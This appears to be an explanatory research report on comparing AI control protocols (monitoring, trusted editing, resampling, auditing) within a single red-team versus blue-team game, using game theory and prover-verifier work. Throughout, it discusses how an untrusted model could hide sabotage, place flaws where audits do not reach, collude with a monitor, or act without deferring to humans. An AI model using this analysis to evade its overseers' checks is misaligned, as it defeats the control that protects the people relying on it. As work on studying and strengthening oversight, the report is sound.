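# Comparing AI control protocols in one common game

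## Why results about control protocols are hard to compare

An AI control protocol is a fixed procedure for using and checking an AI model's work without assuming that the model is trustworthy. The overseer, such as a company or a team of engineers, carries out the protocol and is responsible for the result. The model that does the work is called the untrusted model. It is capable and may be harmless, but the overseer does not assume that it acts in good faith. Many protocols also use a trusted model, usually a weaker one, that the overseer assumes is not working against them. In the standard case, a company asks the untrusted model to write software and worries that one line among several thousand good ones leaks passwords.

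AI produces too much work for people to read all of it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite company reports that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They argue that the volume could overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. A trusted model is cheap enough to run on everything, but it is weaker and may miss what a more capable model has hidden. The overseer therefore has to ration its best checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares the monitored model to an untrusted insider at a company and recommends having a system that is cheap to run check everything first and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive one.

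### Four families of protocol

Most protocols belong to one of four families, or combine several.

- In monitoring, another model reviews the untrusted model's work and flags whatever looks suspicious.
- In trusted editing, a trusted model revises the work before anyone uses it.
- In resampling, the overseer requests the same piece of work again, to compare it with the first version or to replace it.
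- In auditing, a person or a reliable system carefully checks a selected part of the work.

Control protocols often combine techniques. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a form of monitoring in which the monitor gives each output a suspicion score and a human audits the outputs with the highest scores. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats resampling, blocking and rolling back as safeguards that a protocol adds to simply monitoring a model's actions.

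In the context of control protocols, "auditing" means only the careful checking of selected work, and the audit budget is the number of these checks the overseer can make. Related work also uses the word in other senses. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) uses it for examining a model before its release, and the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose test whether the human developers understand what their AI systems have built.

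### Red team, blue team and the value of a game

Researchers usually test a protocol by having people attack it. The vocabulary comes from security exercises. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack, and the blue team as the group that defends, under rules that a neutral party sets and monitors. In AI control, the blue team chooses the protocol, and the red team looks for the untrusted model behaviour that makes the protocol do worst. The red team doesn't need to believe that the model is actually hostile. A protocol that withstands the worst behaviour the red team can find will presumably withstand milder behaviour too.

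When two sides have opposed aims and each chooses with the other in mind, they are playing a game in the mathematical sense. A penalty kick in football is about the smallest useful example. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches. *Data*, a set of slides from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's game theory course, reduces those kicks to two directions. The table gives the share of kicks that ended in a goal; left means the same side of the goal for both players.

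| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

A strategy is a complete plan that says what a player does in every situation it can meet. In a penalty there is only one situation, so each player has two strategies, left and right. A payoff is the number that says how good an outcome is for a player. The kicker's payoff is the chance of a goal and the keeper's is the chance of no goal, so whatever one gains the other loses. Such a game is zero-sum. (Strictly, the two payoffs here add up to 100% and not to zero, but a constant total leaves the players just as opposed, and game theorists treat the two cases alike.)

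If a kicker always shoots left, the keeper learns to dive left and the kicker scores 58% of the time. If he always shoots right, the keeper learns to dive right and he scores 70%. He does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing randomly among strategies with set probabilities. Let q be the probability that he shoots left. Against a keeper who dives left, he scores 58q + 93(1 − q) = 93 − 35q percent of the time, and against one who dives right, 95q + 70(1 − q) = 70 + 25q percent. The keeper will pick the dive with the lower scoring rate, so the kicker wants to make that lower rate as high as possible, which happens when the two rates are equal. Setting 93 − 35q = 70 + 25q gives q = 23/60, or about 38%, and a scoring rate of about 79.6%.

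The same calculation for the keeper has him diving left about 42% of the time, which holds the kicker to a 79.6% chance of scoring wherever he shoots. This equals the chance the kicker can guarantee himself. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' guarantees are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided that both players may mix. This shared number is the value of the game. For the defending side, which corresponds to the blue team, the value is the payoff it can guarantee against the best reply. The keeper can guarantee a 20.4% chance of no goal, even if the kicker knows exactly how often he dives each way.

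Professionals seem to play roughly like this. Palacios-Huerta found that kickers' and keepers' success rates did not differ significantly with the direction they chose, and that their earlier choices did not help predict the next one.

Every figure in the table depends on both players' strategies. The 95% scoring rate for shots to the left applies only against keepers who dive right, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether shooting left is a good idea. Similarly, a claim that a protocol catches 90% of harmful actions depends on the attack strategy used against it, which is usually left out.

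### Two reports that nobody can rank yet

Catch rates reported by different research teams don't by themselves show which control protocol is better. Suppose the protocol in Report A caught 90% of the untrusted model's harmful actions, and a different protocol in Report B caught 70%. The protocol in Report A may be better, but a few invented details about the two tests are enough to reverse that conclusion.

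Suppose that in both experiments the untrusted model took 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and that "caught" means "flagged for a careful check".

| | Report A | Report B |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 191 of 990 | 13 of 990 |
| Checks needed to look at every flag | 200 | 20 |

Protocol A has fewer misses (harmful actions that go unflagged) than protocol B but almost fifteen times as many false alarms (harmless actions that get flagged). Which is better depends on the audit budget. With 200 checks, an overseer finds 9 harmful actions using protocol A. Using protocol B, it finds 7, plus about 0.5 more on average if it spends the 180 spare checks on randomly chosen unflagged work. With only 20 checks, it still finds 7 using protocol B, but using protocol A it can check only a tenth of the 200 flags, and if it picks them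 at random it finds 0.9 harmful actions on average. On these numbers, protocol A is better only when the budget is above about 165 checks. Sorting the flags by suspicion would help protocol A, perhaps a lot, but a reader can't know how much unless Report A includes the sorting. A catch rate is of very little use without the number of false alarms, since a protocol that flags every action catches 100% of the harmful ones.

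The choice of tasks matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a measure similar to the catch rate. This is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One category, political activity, had produced success rates above 80% on two well-known models. They judged that complying would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the category's ten requests; seven were borderline and two were harmless. The high rates therefore came at least partly from the choice of requests. Report A's 90% could also come partly from its choice of tasks. If its harmful actions were crude, such as deleting a file in plain view, then catching 90% of them is unimpressive, and catching 70%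 of subtle sabotage in long programs might be a far better result.

Then there is how hard the red team tried. Chouldechova and colleagues take apart a study whose authors reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for a rival. For each request, the first figure rested on 392 responses from the model, with a success if the best of them succeeded. The second rested on a single response. With 392 tries, even a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no attack technique at all, 50 times each at a setting that makes responses more random, and reached 83% on a model against which the best specialised method in another study had scored 88%. (The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the comparison is rough.)

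The same arithmetic applies to the two reports. Suppose that the red team in Report A had one try at each act of sabotage, while the red team in Report B had ten, and Report B counted a success for the protocol only if it stopped all ten. If the tries are independent, protocol A would stop all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Protocol B, which managed 70% under the harder rule, would have to stop about 96.5% of single tries. Protocol B would therefore be much stronger, despite its lower reported score. The tries may not be independent, and the calculation would change if the overseer shut the model down after the first catch, so a reader would need to know these details before comparing the scores. Red-team effort also varies in ways other than the number of tries. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the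 safeguards of two models released six months apart.

An attack can also be too weak to show which of two protocols is better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar point about testing models: if testers would succeed equally often against a safe model and an unsafe one, their failure is no evidence of which one they tested. By the same reasoning, if a mediocre protocol would also have caught 90% of the sabotage in Report A, the 90% reflects how easy the sabotage was to catch rather than how good the protocol is.

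The same problem arises outside AI. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport screeners by sending people through checkpoints with hidden mock weapons or explosives. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, the tests that local TSA staff had been running. Screeners did worse against the contractor, and the agency concluded that its earlier figures had probably overstated their performance (Grover 2016, *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness*, testimony to the US Senate). *TSA Covert Testing*, a later report by GAO, the congressional audit office, gives some likely reasons. The official in charge of local tests at one airport routinely stood at the checkpoint while they ran, and a screener at another said that staff often recognised the test bag. About 80 local teams also built their own test bags, partly from items they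 bought themselves, and TSA officials acknowledged that some bags were easier to catch than others. The written scenarios were the same throughout, but the red team and, to some extent, the tasks differed.

Even with all of that fixed, somebody has to decide which actions count as harmful and which count as caught. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Because the judge's errors fall differently on the two systems, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% on average. Kaur concludes more generally that a measured harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers try to draw out harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind, and the sampling. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

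### The question

An overseer who has to pick a protocol needs to compare results, even though it is safer to read each one only as a fact about its own experiment's tasks, models, budgets and scoring rules. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes one approach to oversight that combines several control strategies and tries to quantify their joint chance of success. It is hard to see how anyone could do that with numbers from different games.

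The alternative is to put the protocols into one game. Monitoring, trusted editing, resampling and auditing would become strategies of the same blue team, with the same audit budget, against the same red team, and the payoffs would fill one table like the one for penalties. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They model AI oversight as a contest between a defender with limited checks and an attacker who observes the defender's strategy before choosing where to strike. They also acknowledge that estimating the payoffs in real systems is a key difficulty. In football the payoffs can be found by counting goals, but with AI models they have to come from experiments, and a different choice of tasks or attackers would change them.

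The question is whether these four families of protocols can be evaluated as strategies in one game. If they can, the remaining questions are what the game must specify, how to solve and estimate it, and which results carry over from one setup to another. An outline of each protocol is enough to answer these questions, because this report is about comparing protocols, not building them.

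## What a common game has to specify

A game is fully specified when two research teams could run it separately and expect the same results, apart from chance. Suppose a company asks an untrusted model to write a program in ten parts and can have at most three of them audited. Even with these numbers, most of the game is still unspecified.

### The parts of the game

The players are the blue team and the red team. The company's other helpers, such as the trusted model and a human auditor, aren't players because they don't choose a strategy. The trusted model follows the protocol, and its error rates are part of the rules of the game, as is the rate at which the auditor overlooks flaws. The rest is random, such as which program the company needs this week. Game theorists often treat chance as an extra player with a fixed strategy that everybody knows.

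The game has to list the moves available to each player. The blue team might be able to accept a part, have the trusted model edit it, request it again or use an audit on it. The red team decides whether the untrusted model writes honest code or sabotage, and how well it hides the sabotage. If the red team's list is too short, every protocol looks safer than it is. If the red team may spread a flaw across several parts against one protocol but not against another, the two protocols are being tested in different games.

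What each player observes can matter as much as what it can do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer has the old or new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives their shared payoff from running the code; the payoff from not running it is 0.

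| | Code suits the old version | Code suits the new version |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

The assistant can run the code, drop it or ask the person. If it always asks, the person should refuse on the old version, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new version, where it is worth +2. The average payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version, which raises the average to 7/4. If both could see everything, they would run only matching code and average 2. So even with no conflict of interest, whether the assistant should ask depends on who can see what. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make it optimal for the assistant to ask less often. In a control experiment,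 the corresponding details include whether the monitor sees only the finished code or also the reasoning behind it, and whether the untrusted model learns the results of earlier audits.

The game also has to specify who chooses a strategy first, which can differ from who moves first during play. The untrusted model may hand in its work before any check takes place, even though the company settled on its protocol weeks earlier. In a leader–follower game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower picks its best reply. If the red team learns which three parts the company will audit before placing its one flaw, it can put the flaw elsewhere and the audits never find it. If the company draws the three parts at random and keeps them secret, the audits find the flaw 30% of the time.

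The rules must also specify how the situation changes from one move to the next. For example, an audit reduces the remaining budget, and a flawed part that the company accepts stays in the program, where later sabotage may build on it.

A common game has to specify when play ends, which is easy to forget but has a large effect on expected harm. Suppose the untrusted model attempts ten acts of sabotage and the protocol catches each with probability 90%, independently. If the company keeps running the model after catching it, one act succeeds on average. If it shuts the model down after the first catch, the average number of successes is 0.1 + 0.1² + 0.1³ and so on, or about 0.11. Expected harm differs by a factor of nine even though the protocol's catch rate is the same.

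Finally, the game has to assign each outcome a numerical value, which requires a single scale for misses, false alarms and the resources spent on checking.

### The same game in symbols

*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) introduces a notation for games with hidden information that can represent all of these parts. For two players, it needs the following symbols.

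| Symbol | Meaning | In the company's game |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| N = {1, 2} | the players | 1 is the blue team, 2 is the red team |
| W, with start w₀ | the possible states of the world | the code so far, its hidden flaws, the audits left |
| p(w) | the players who act in state w | the red team while the model is writing |
| Aᵢ(w) | the moves open to player i in state w | accept, edit, request again, audit |
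| T(w, a) | the probability of each next state after the moves a | how often an audit finds a flaw |
| Oᵢ(w, a, w′) | what player i observes when w turns into w′ | a suspicion score from the monitor |
| Rᵢ(w, a) | the reward to player i | a loss for each flaw that gets through |

In each state w, the players in p(w) choose their moves, which together form the joint move a. The world then changes to a new state w′ drawn from T(w, a), and each player receives an observation and a reward. This repeats until the game reaches a terminal state, where no player acts.

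Oᵢ represents the hidden information. Suppose the untrusted model submits part 4 with a flaw, the monitor gives it a suspicion score of 0.3, and the blue team sees only the score. A harmless part 4 could have received the same score. The flawed and harmless cases are different states in W, but the blue team can't tell them apart, so it has to treat them alike.

A player's information state, sᵢ, is the sequence of everything the player has observed and done so far. A strategy πᵢ gives a probability for each available move in every information state where player i acts. A control protocol is a strategy for the blue team, π₁. One example is "Audit every part that scores above 0.5 until the audits run out", which relies only on what the blue team can see.

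Write u₁(π₁, π₂) for the blue team's expected total reward when the two sides play π₁ and π₂. If the game is zero-sum, its value is

v = max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of u₁(π₁, π₂) ].

As with the penalty kicks, the blue team picks the protocol whose worst case (the inner part) is best.

Kovařík and colleagues divide each observation into a private part and a public part. Information is public if every player receives it and can tell that everyone else has it too, like a card dealt face up. An announced protocol is public, but the monitor's scores usually aren't. Players may also receive rewards without seeing them, as a blue team can when it never learns that a flaw got through.

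Researchers have already modelled red-team exercises for AI control formally, as leader–follower games with partial information.

### A precedent: provers and verifiers

In a neighbouring field, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) puts several oversight protocols into one framework and tests them on the same tasks. The framework builds on the interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. A weak but trustworthy verifier exchanges messages with a powerful but untrustworthy prover, then accepts or rejects a claim. In the paper's main example, the claim is that a piece of code meets its specification. The verifier can't do the programming task itself, but it may be able to check the result by questioning the prover.

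Let x be an input, here a specification and some code, and let S be the set of inputs for which the claim is true. A good proof system has two properties.

- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c when it talks to the intended prover.
- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever prover it talks to.

For a control protocol, ε_c would limit false alarms and ε_s would limit misses. Completeness needs only one helpful prover, while soundness has to hold against every prover, just as the value of a game has to hold against the best reply.

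Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if ε_c + ε_s is less than 1. A verifier that ignores everything and accepts with probability c has ε_c = 1 − c and ε_s = c, which add up to 1, so a valid system only has to beat guessing. This low bar hardly matters in classical interactive proofs, because the verifier can reduce both errors by repeating the conversation.

Repetition helps less when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements and she checks one at random, she finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, however cleverly the AI defends the schedule. More checks make her less likely to accept a bad schedule, but also more likely to reject a good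 one. Suppose there are 200 requirements and a bad schedule breaks only one. She checks different requirements at random, rejects the schedule at the first failure, always notices a real conflict, and mistakes a met requirement for a conflict 1% of the time. With 20 checks she accepts a good schedule 82% of the time and a bad one 74% of the time. With 100 checks the figures fall to 37% and 18%. Which number of checks is better depends on how harmful it is to reject a good schedule or accept a bad one, which completeness and soundness don't measure.

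### One framework for several protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day describe all their protocols as messaging games. A channel is a set of players who can read each other's messages, and a player sees only the channels it belongs to. A rule μ(c, t) determines, possibly at random, who may speak in channel c at time t. If the rule selects nobody, chance sends the message, which is how the input x reaches everyone at the start. Play ends when a verifier sends 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) in a special channel.

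Channels and the speaking rule determine most of what the players can observe and when they move. For instance, if two provers have separate channels, neither can see the other's messages directly, but the verifier can question one about part of the other's answer. Control protocols differ in similar ways. Having a second model check the untrusted model's code is a different kind of check if the two models can exchange messages.

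A messaging game counts as a generalised prover–verifier game if it meets four conditions.

1. The verifier that makes the decision does better exactly when it is more likely to give the correct answer.
2. The verifiers can't solve the problem without useful help. If the provers send random messages, the verifiers do much worse than the best possible result.
3. Any prover could solve the problem if it made the decision itself.
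4. The provers and verifiers don't have fully aligned aims. In some cases a verifier can end up worse off while a prover doesn't.

The middle two conditions describe a weak trusted model and a capable untrusted one fairly well. The first condition fits AI control less well, because it rewards only correct answers and has no penalty for checking. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that research on AI control assumes that reliable human labour is limited, whereas their verifiers learn from examples with known answers.

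The framework lets them put protocols side by side. The last column gives the class of problems that each protocol can check in theory.

| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Rounds | Class |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Single message: the prover writes once, the verifier decides | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier: one piece of evidence, from a helpful or an unhelpful prover | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
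| Debate: two provers argue for different answers | 2 | 1 | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof: prover and verifier take turns | 1 | 1 | many | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers who can't confer during questioning | 2 | 1 | many | NEXP |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. MA also allows the verifier to check at random. PSPACE covers whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and NEXP covers problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Each class contains the ones before it. (Two further protocols have three verifiers each and add zero knowledge, which means that the verifier learns nothing except the answer.)

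The last column ranks the protocols in a sense, but that ranking holds only for provers with unlimited computing power and players who have reached an equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching strategies. It also leaves out the resources each conversation uses. Knowing that one protocol reaches NEXP is therefore not much help to an overseer who has only three audits and a tired reviewer.

### When equilibrium is the wrong target

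The single-message protocol comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Their prover always tries to get a "yes", even when that is wrong, and their verifier tries to be right. They varied who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn which case they face, which gives eight games with the same players, messages and payoffs. For each game, they asked whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium (equilibrium is necessary) and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound (equilibrium is sufficient).

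| Order of choices | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :--- |
| Verifier first, then prover and case in either order | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, then the case | yes | no | the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither can start cooperating alone |
| Prover, verifier, case | no | no | the prover does best by sending messages without any information |
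| Any order in which the verifier knows the case before it chooses | no | no | the verifier just gives the right answer for that case |

The last row covers four of the eight games. A verifier that already knows the case can always say yes or always say no, whichever is correct, and nobody learns anything about how to check. Similarly, if the blue team in a control experiment could adjust its protocol after seeing which test actions were harmful, the protocol would score perfectly but be useless on the next program.

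These results assume that some verifier can get every case right without randomising. Hammond and Adam-Day drop this assumption and find that having the verifier choose first is no longer enough. They construct a single-message game with this order in which a valid proof system exists, but being an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for being valid.

The valid proof system in their example shows why equilibrium isn't necessary. It has two correct inputs and two incorrect ones. The verifier always accepts the correct inputs, and it accepts each incorrect input with probability at most 5/8, whichever of its three strategies the prover uses. Under the prover's current strategy, that probability is 3/8 for both incorrect inputs. The prover could raise it to 5/8 for one of them by switching strategies, so the pair is not an equilibrium. The system is still sound because the 5/8 bound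 holds for every prover, whether or not this one has found its best attack.

The other half of the result is more worrying for test designers, because the players in the single-message game optimize average performance over the inputs they expect. If one kind of correct input is very common, the verifier gains most by getting that kind right, even if it does so by accepting nearly everything. It can then be at equilibrium, with a good average, while failing badly on rare inputs. The same danger exists in the two invented reports on control protocols, where 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, so an overseer who never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time while stopping no sabotage.

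Hammond and Adam-Day repair the game by changing the payoffs. Let E₁, the completeness error, be the verifier's highest error rate on any correct input, and let E₀, the soundness error, be its highest error rate on any incorrect one. The verifier tries to minimize E₁ + E₀, so it now works directly on the quantities that define a valid proof system. The prover tries to minimize E₁ − E₀, because its goal is a "yes" in both cases. If the verifier chooses first and a valid system exists, approximate equilibria and valid systems coincide.

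Changing the payoffs can also affect how much useful work gets done. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate solving a problem from writing the solution in a checkable form. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, their system got 56.9% right, compared with 22.3% for a model they trained in a more standard prover–verifier game and 57.0% for the solver alone. They suggest that the standard version may also have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They prove that equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness in their game too, but the proof relies on a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly, which a weak overseer is unlikely to have.

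### The protocols in practice

Hammond and Adam-Day ran two experiments, each with several protocols on the same tasks. In the simpler one, the players had to decide whether two networks of points and lines, with about ten points each, had the same structure. The dataset contained 10,000 such networks, and the researchers limited the verifier's abilities so that it could not do the task well on its own. The turn-taking protocol did best by a wide margin, with verifiers that learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly, and the others brought no improvement. The task explains much of this result, because a verifier can pick a random point in one network and challenge the prover to find its counterpart in the other. The verifier can't send a challenge in the single-message protocol, and this strategy seems to be harder to learn with two provers. A different puzzle might well have favoured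 a different protocol.

Their larger experiment used Python programming problems. For each problem, they took two human solutions and had GPT-4o mini insert a subtle bug into one. They checked that the altered program was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was only seven edits. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The two interactive proof protocols, one with a single prover and one with two, had the highest average accuracy, a gain of about 11%.

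Besides measuring average accuracy, the researchers had the trained models judge every program ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times. The two-prover protocol did better on this rough test of worst-case performance.

Under the original training method, the debate verifier and the verifier that worked alone had drifted towards rejecting too much, because training kept only the conversations in which the verifier had guessed correctly. The researchers then replaced some of the guesses with the true answers. The verifier that worked alone became much more accurate. Average accuracy rose for some protocols and fell for others, and debate did particularly well on the worst-case measure. The framework and the programs hadn't changed, so a complete set of rules doesn't determine the ranking by itself. The ranking also depends on how well each side has learned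 to play. For control protocols, the red team's training would matter at least as much as the blue team's.

### A game in which both sides cooperate

The prover in these games gains from a wrong "yes". *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) assumes a much less adversarial AI agent. At each step, the agent proposes an action and chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask (defer to a human), while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati deliberately gave the human no way to intervene when the agent plays, so that they could study what would make an agent defer of its own accord.

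Overman and Bayati's main guarantee is that, under two assumptions, an agent that gains by acting more independently can't make the human worse off. The first is that the game is a potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks both players' incentives. For any pair of strategies, the agent's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's strategy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the agent's strategy. If the agent gains by switching from ask to play, Φ must have risen, because the agent's extra term stays the same. The human's value changes by that increase in Φ plus any change in the human's extra term. The second assumption, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's extra term doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the human's value can't fall.

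The simplest way to meet these assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the guarantee is then straightforward, since whatever helps one player helps the other. They also prove that if the players share rewards and some safe way to play exists, there is a safe way to play with as little oversight as possible. If the rewards are almost the same, with a private part of at most κ per step for each player, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 400κ, so small differences between the rewards can add up.

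The cooperation itself works well in their tests. One test had 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email or a smart lock and the user's instructions leave out something important. They trained two language models with a shared reward, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The models learned when a check was worthwhile. Over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the risky steps and 2.7% of the safe ones.

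None of this carries over to a red team. A hostile agent would always choose play, and under the rules of this game nobody could stop it. Overman and Bayati say they are modelling failures that happen without any intent to subvert oversight, and the game is a reasonable choice for those failures. But it can't be the common game for protocols that are supposed to withstand sabotage.

The original Oversight Game also assumes that both players have full information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) drops that assumption but keeps the shared reward. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 70% chance that this is safe (payoff 430) and a 30% chance that it is dangerous (payoff −840). The expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve. The robot's sensors show that the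 shelf is about to collapse. But asking reduces the payoff by 100, and if the operator doesn't treat a question as a warning, she will approve the action anyway. The robot therefore has no reason to ask, and the shelf collapses.

If the robot and the operator both know in advance that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the operator will stop the action as soon as the robot asks. This prevents the accident without changing the players, moves or payoffs. It works only because the robot shares the operator's goal. If the robot's goal were to make the shelf fall, it would not ask, and an operator who took its silence as a sign of safety would be worse off than one who ignored the silence.

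## What monitoring, editing, resampling and auditing each assume

Each family of protocols is the common game with some of the company's moves removed. For example, a company that only monitors never edits, and one that only audits has no suspicion scores to guide its audits.

Giving up moves can't raise the value of the game for the blue team, because a blue team with more moves is free to ignore the extra ones. A combination of families is therefore worth at least as much as any of them alone, provided that the red team's options and the cost of each move stay the same. (Test scores needn't follow this rule, since a blue team may play the larger game badly.)

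The families also rest on different assumptions. The table gives a typical version of each.

| | Monitoring | Trusted editing | Resampling | Auditing |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What must the overseer trust? | The monitor's honesty and its skill at spotting harm | The editor's honesty and its skill at removing harm without breaking the work | Whatever compares the versions, and enough variety among them | The auditor, and the rule that selects work to audit |
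| What does the checker see? | The work, and sometimes the reasoning behind it | The work and the original request | Several versions of the same work | The selected work and anything else the auditor asks for |
| Must the action wait? | Yes, if the monitor is there to prevent harm; no, if it only reports | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody can undo the harm |
| Does the check settle the matter? | No, it gives a suspicion score | No, a flaw may survive the edit | No, every version may have the same flaw | Nearly, if the auditor really understands the work |
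| What does it cost? | A cheap model run for each action, plus a closer look at each flag | A cheap model run, plus any loss of quality | Another run of the expensive model for each version | Scarce expert time |

The last two rows are linked, because a conclusive check takes a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. In their audits, developers must show that they thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, though not why an AI model behaves as it does. An auditor looking for sabotage presumably needs to understand the code just as well, and may have to read several other parts of the program to judge one. When reviewers can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code, an audit causes delays in addition to costing wages.

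Standard security games cannot represent most of the table. In the models that Kim and colleagues want to apply to AI oversight, a target is either covered or uncovered, and each player has one payoff for each case. But a part of a program that a weak monitor has looked at is only partly covered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of error, and that nobody has a unified framework for treating them as one defender's resources.

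### Parameters and structure

Many of the differences are only parameters, numbers that an experimenter can change while leaving the rest of the game alone. These include miss rates, false alarm rates, the price of a model run, the number of versions and the audit budget. For example, the game is the same whether a monitor misses 10% or 30% of harmful actions.

The structure of the game depends on whether the checker is honest. The rules can specify a miss rate for an honest monitor, even an unskilled one. If the monitor might be cooperating with the untrusted model, the red team decides what it reports, and no fixed miss rate describes it. The structure also depends on what the checker sees, because that determines which situations the blue team can tell apart.

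Whether harm can be undone also matters. Suppose one of the program's ten parts contains a flaw that does 100 units of harm if nobody finds it. The company audits three parts at random, in secret, and the auditor never overlooks a flaw. If the harm is reversible, the company loses 5 units by undoing it. The table gives the company's expected loss.

| | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
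| Audit before the program runs | 70 | 70 |
| Audit afterwards | 71.5 | 100 |

The timing of an audit matters mainly when harm is irreversible, because a late audit can't undo the harm a flaw has caused, though it may lead the company to shut the model down before the next one. An experiment in which every action is reversible would therefore make late audits look almost as good as early ones.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of AI agents in a similar way. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world. Others have an inverse action that restores the earlier state. The rest are irreversible, either because nothing can compensate for them or because doing so would take too many resources. The last condition makes the boundary partly a matter of degree, so an experimenter could treat the resources needed to undo an action as a parameter, up to the point where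 nobody would spend them and the blue team can no longer use undoing as a move.

The same classification explains why resampling has to come early. The overseer can replace a draft email but can't recall one that has already been sent. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents, recommends that a person approve irreversible actions on outside systems before they happen. In practice, the overseer may not be able to undo much else either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability in such systems, and undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions as rarer still. A test that gives the blue team an "undo" move may therefore give it an ability that most real overseers don't have.

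### Two checks that each miss 10%

The benefit of combining protocols depends on whether their checks fail on the same actions. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of harmful actions, and a harmful action gets through only if both miss it. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, A misses 100. If the monitors' errors are independent, B misses 10 of those 100, so the joint miss rate is 1%. If they always miss the same actions, B misses all 100 and the joint miss rate is 10%, no better than A alone.

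Most real cases fall between the two. For checks with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for checks that always fail together. With p = 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. The correlation can also be slightly negative, and if each monitor catches everything that the other misses, nothing gets through.

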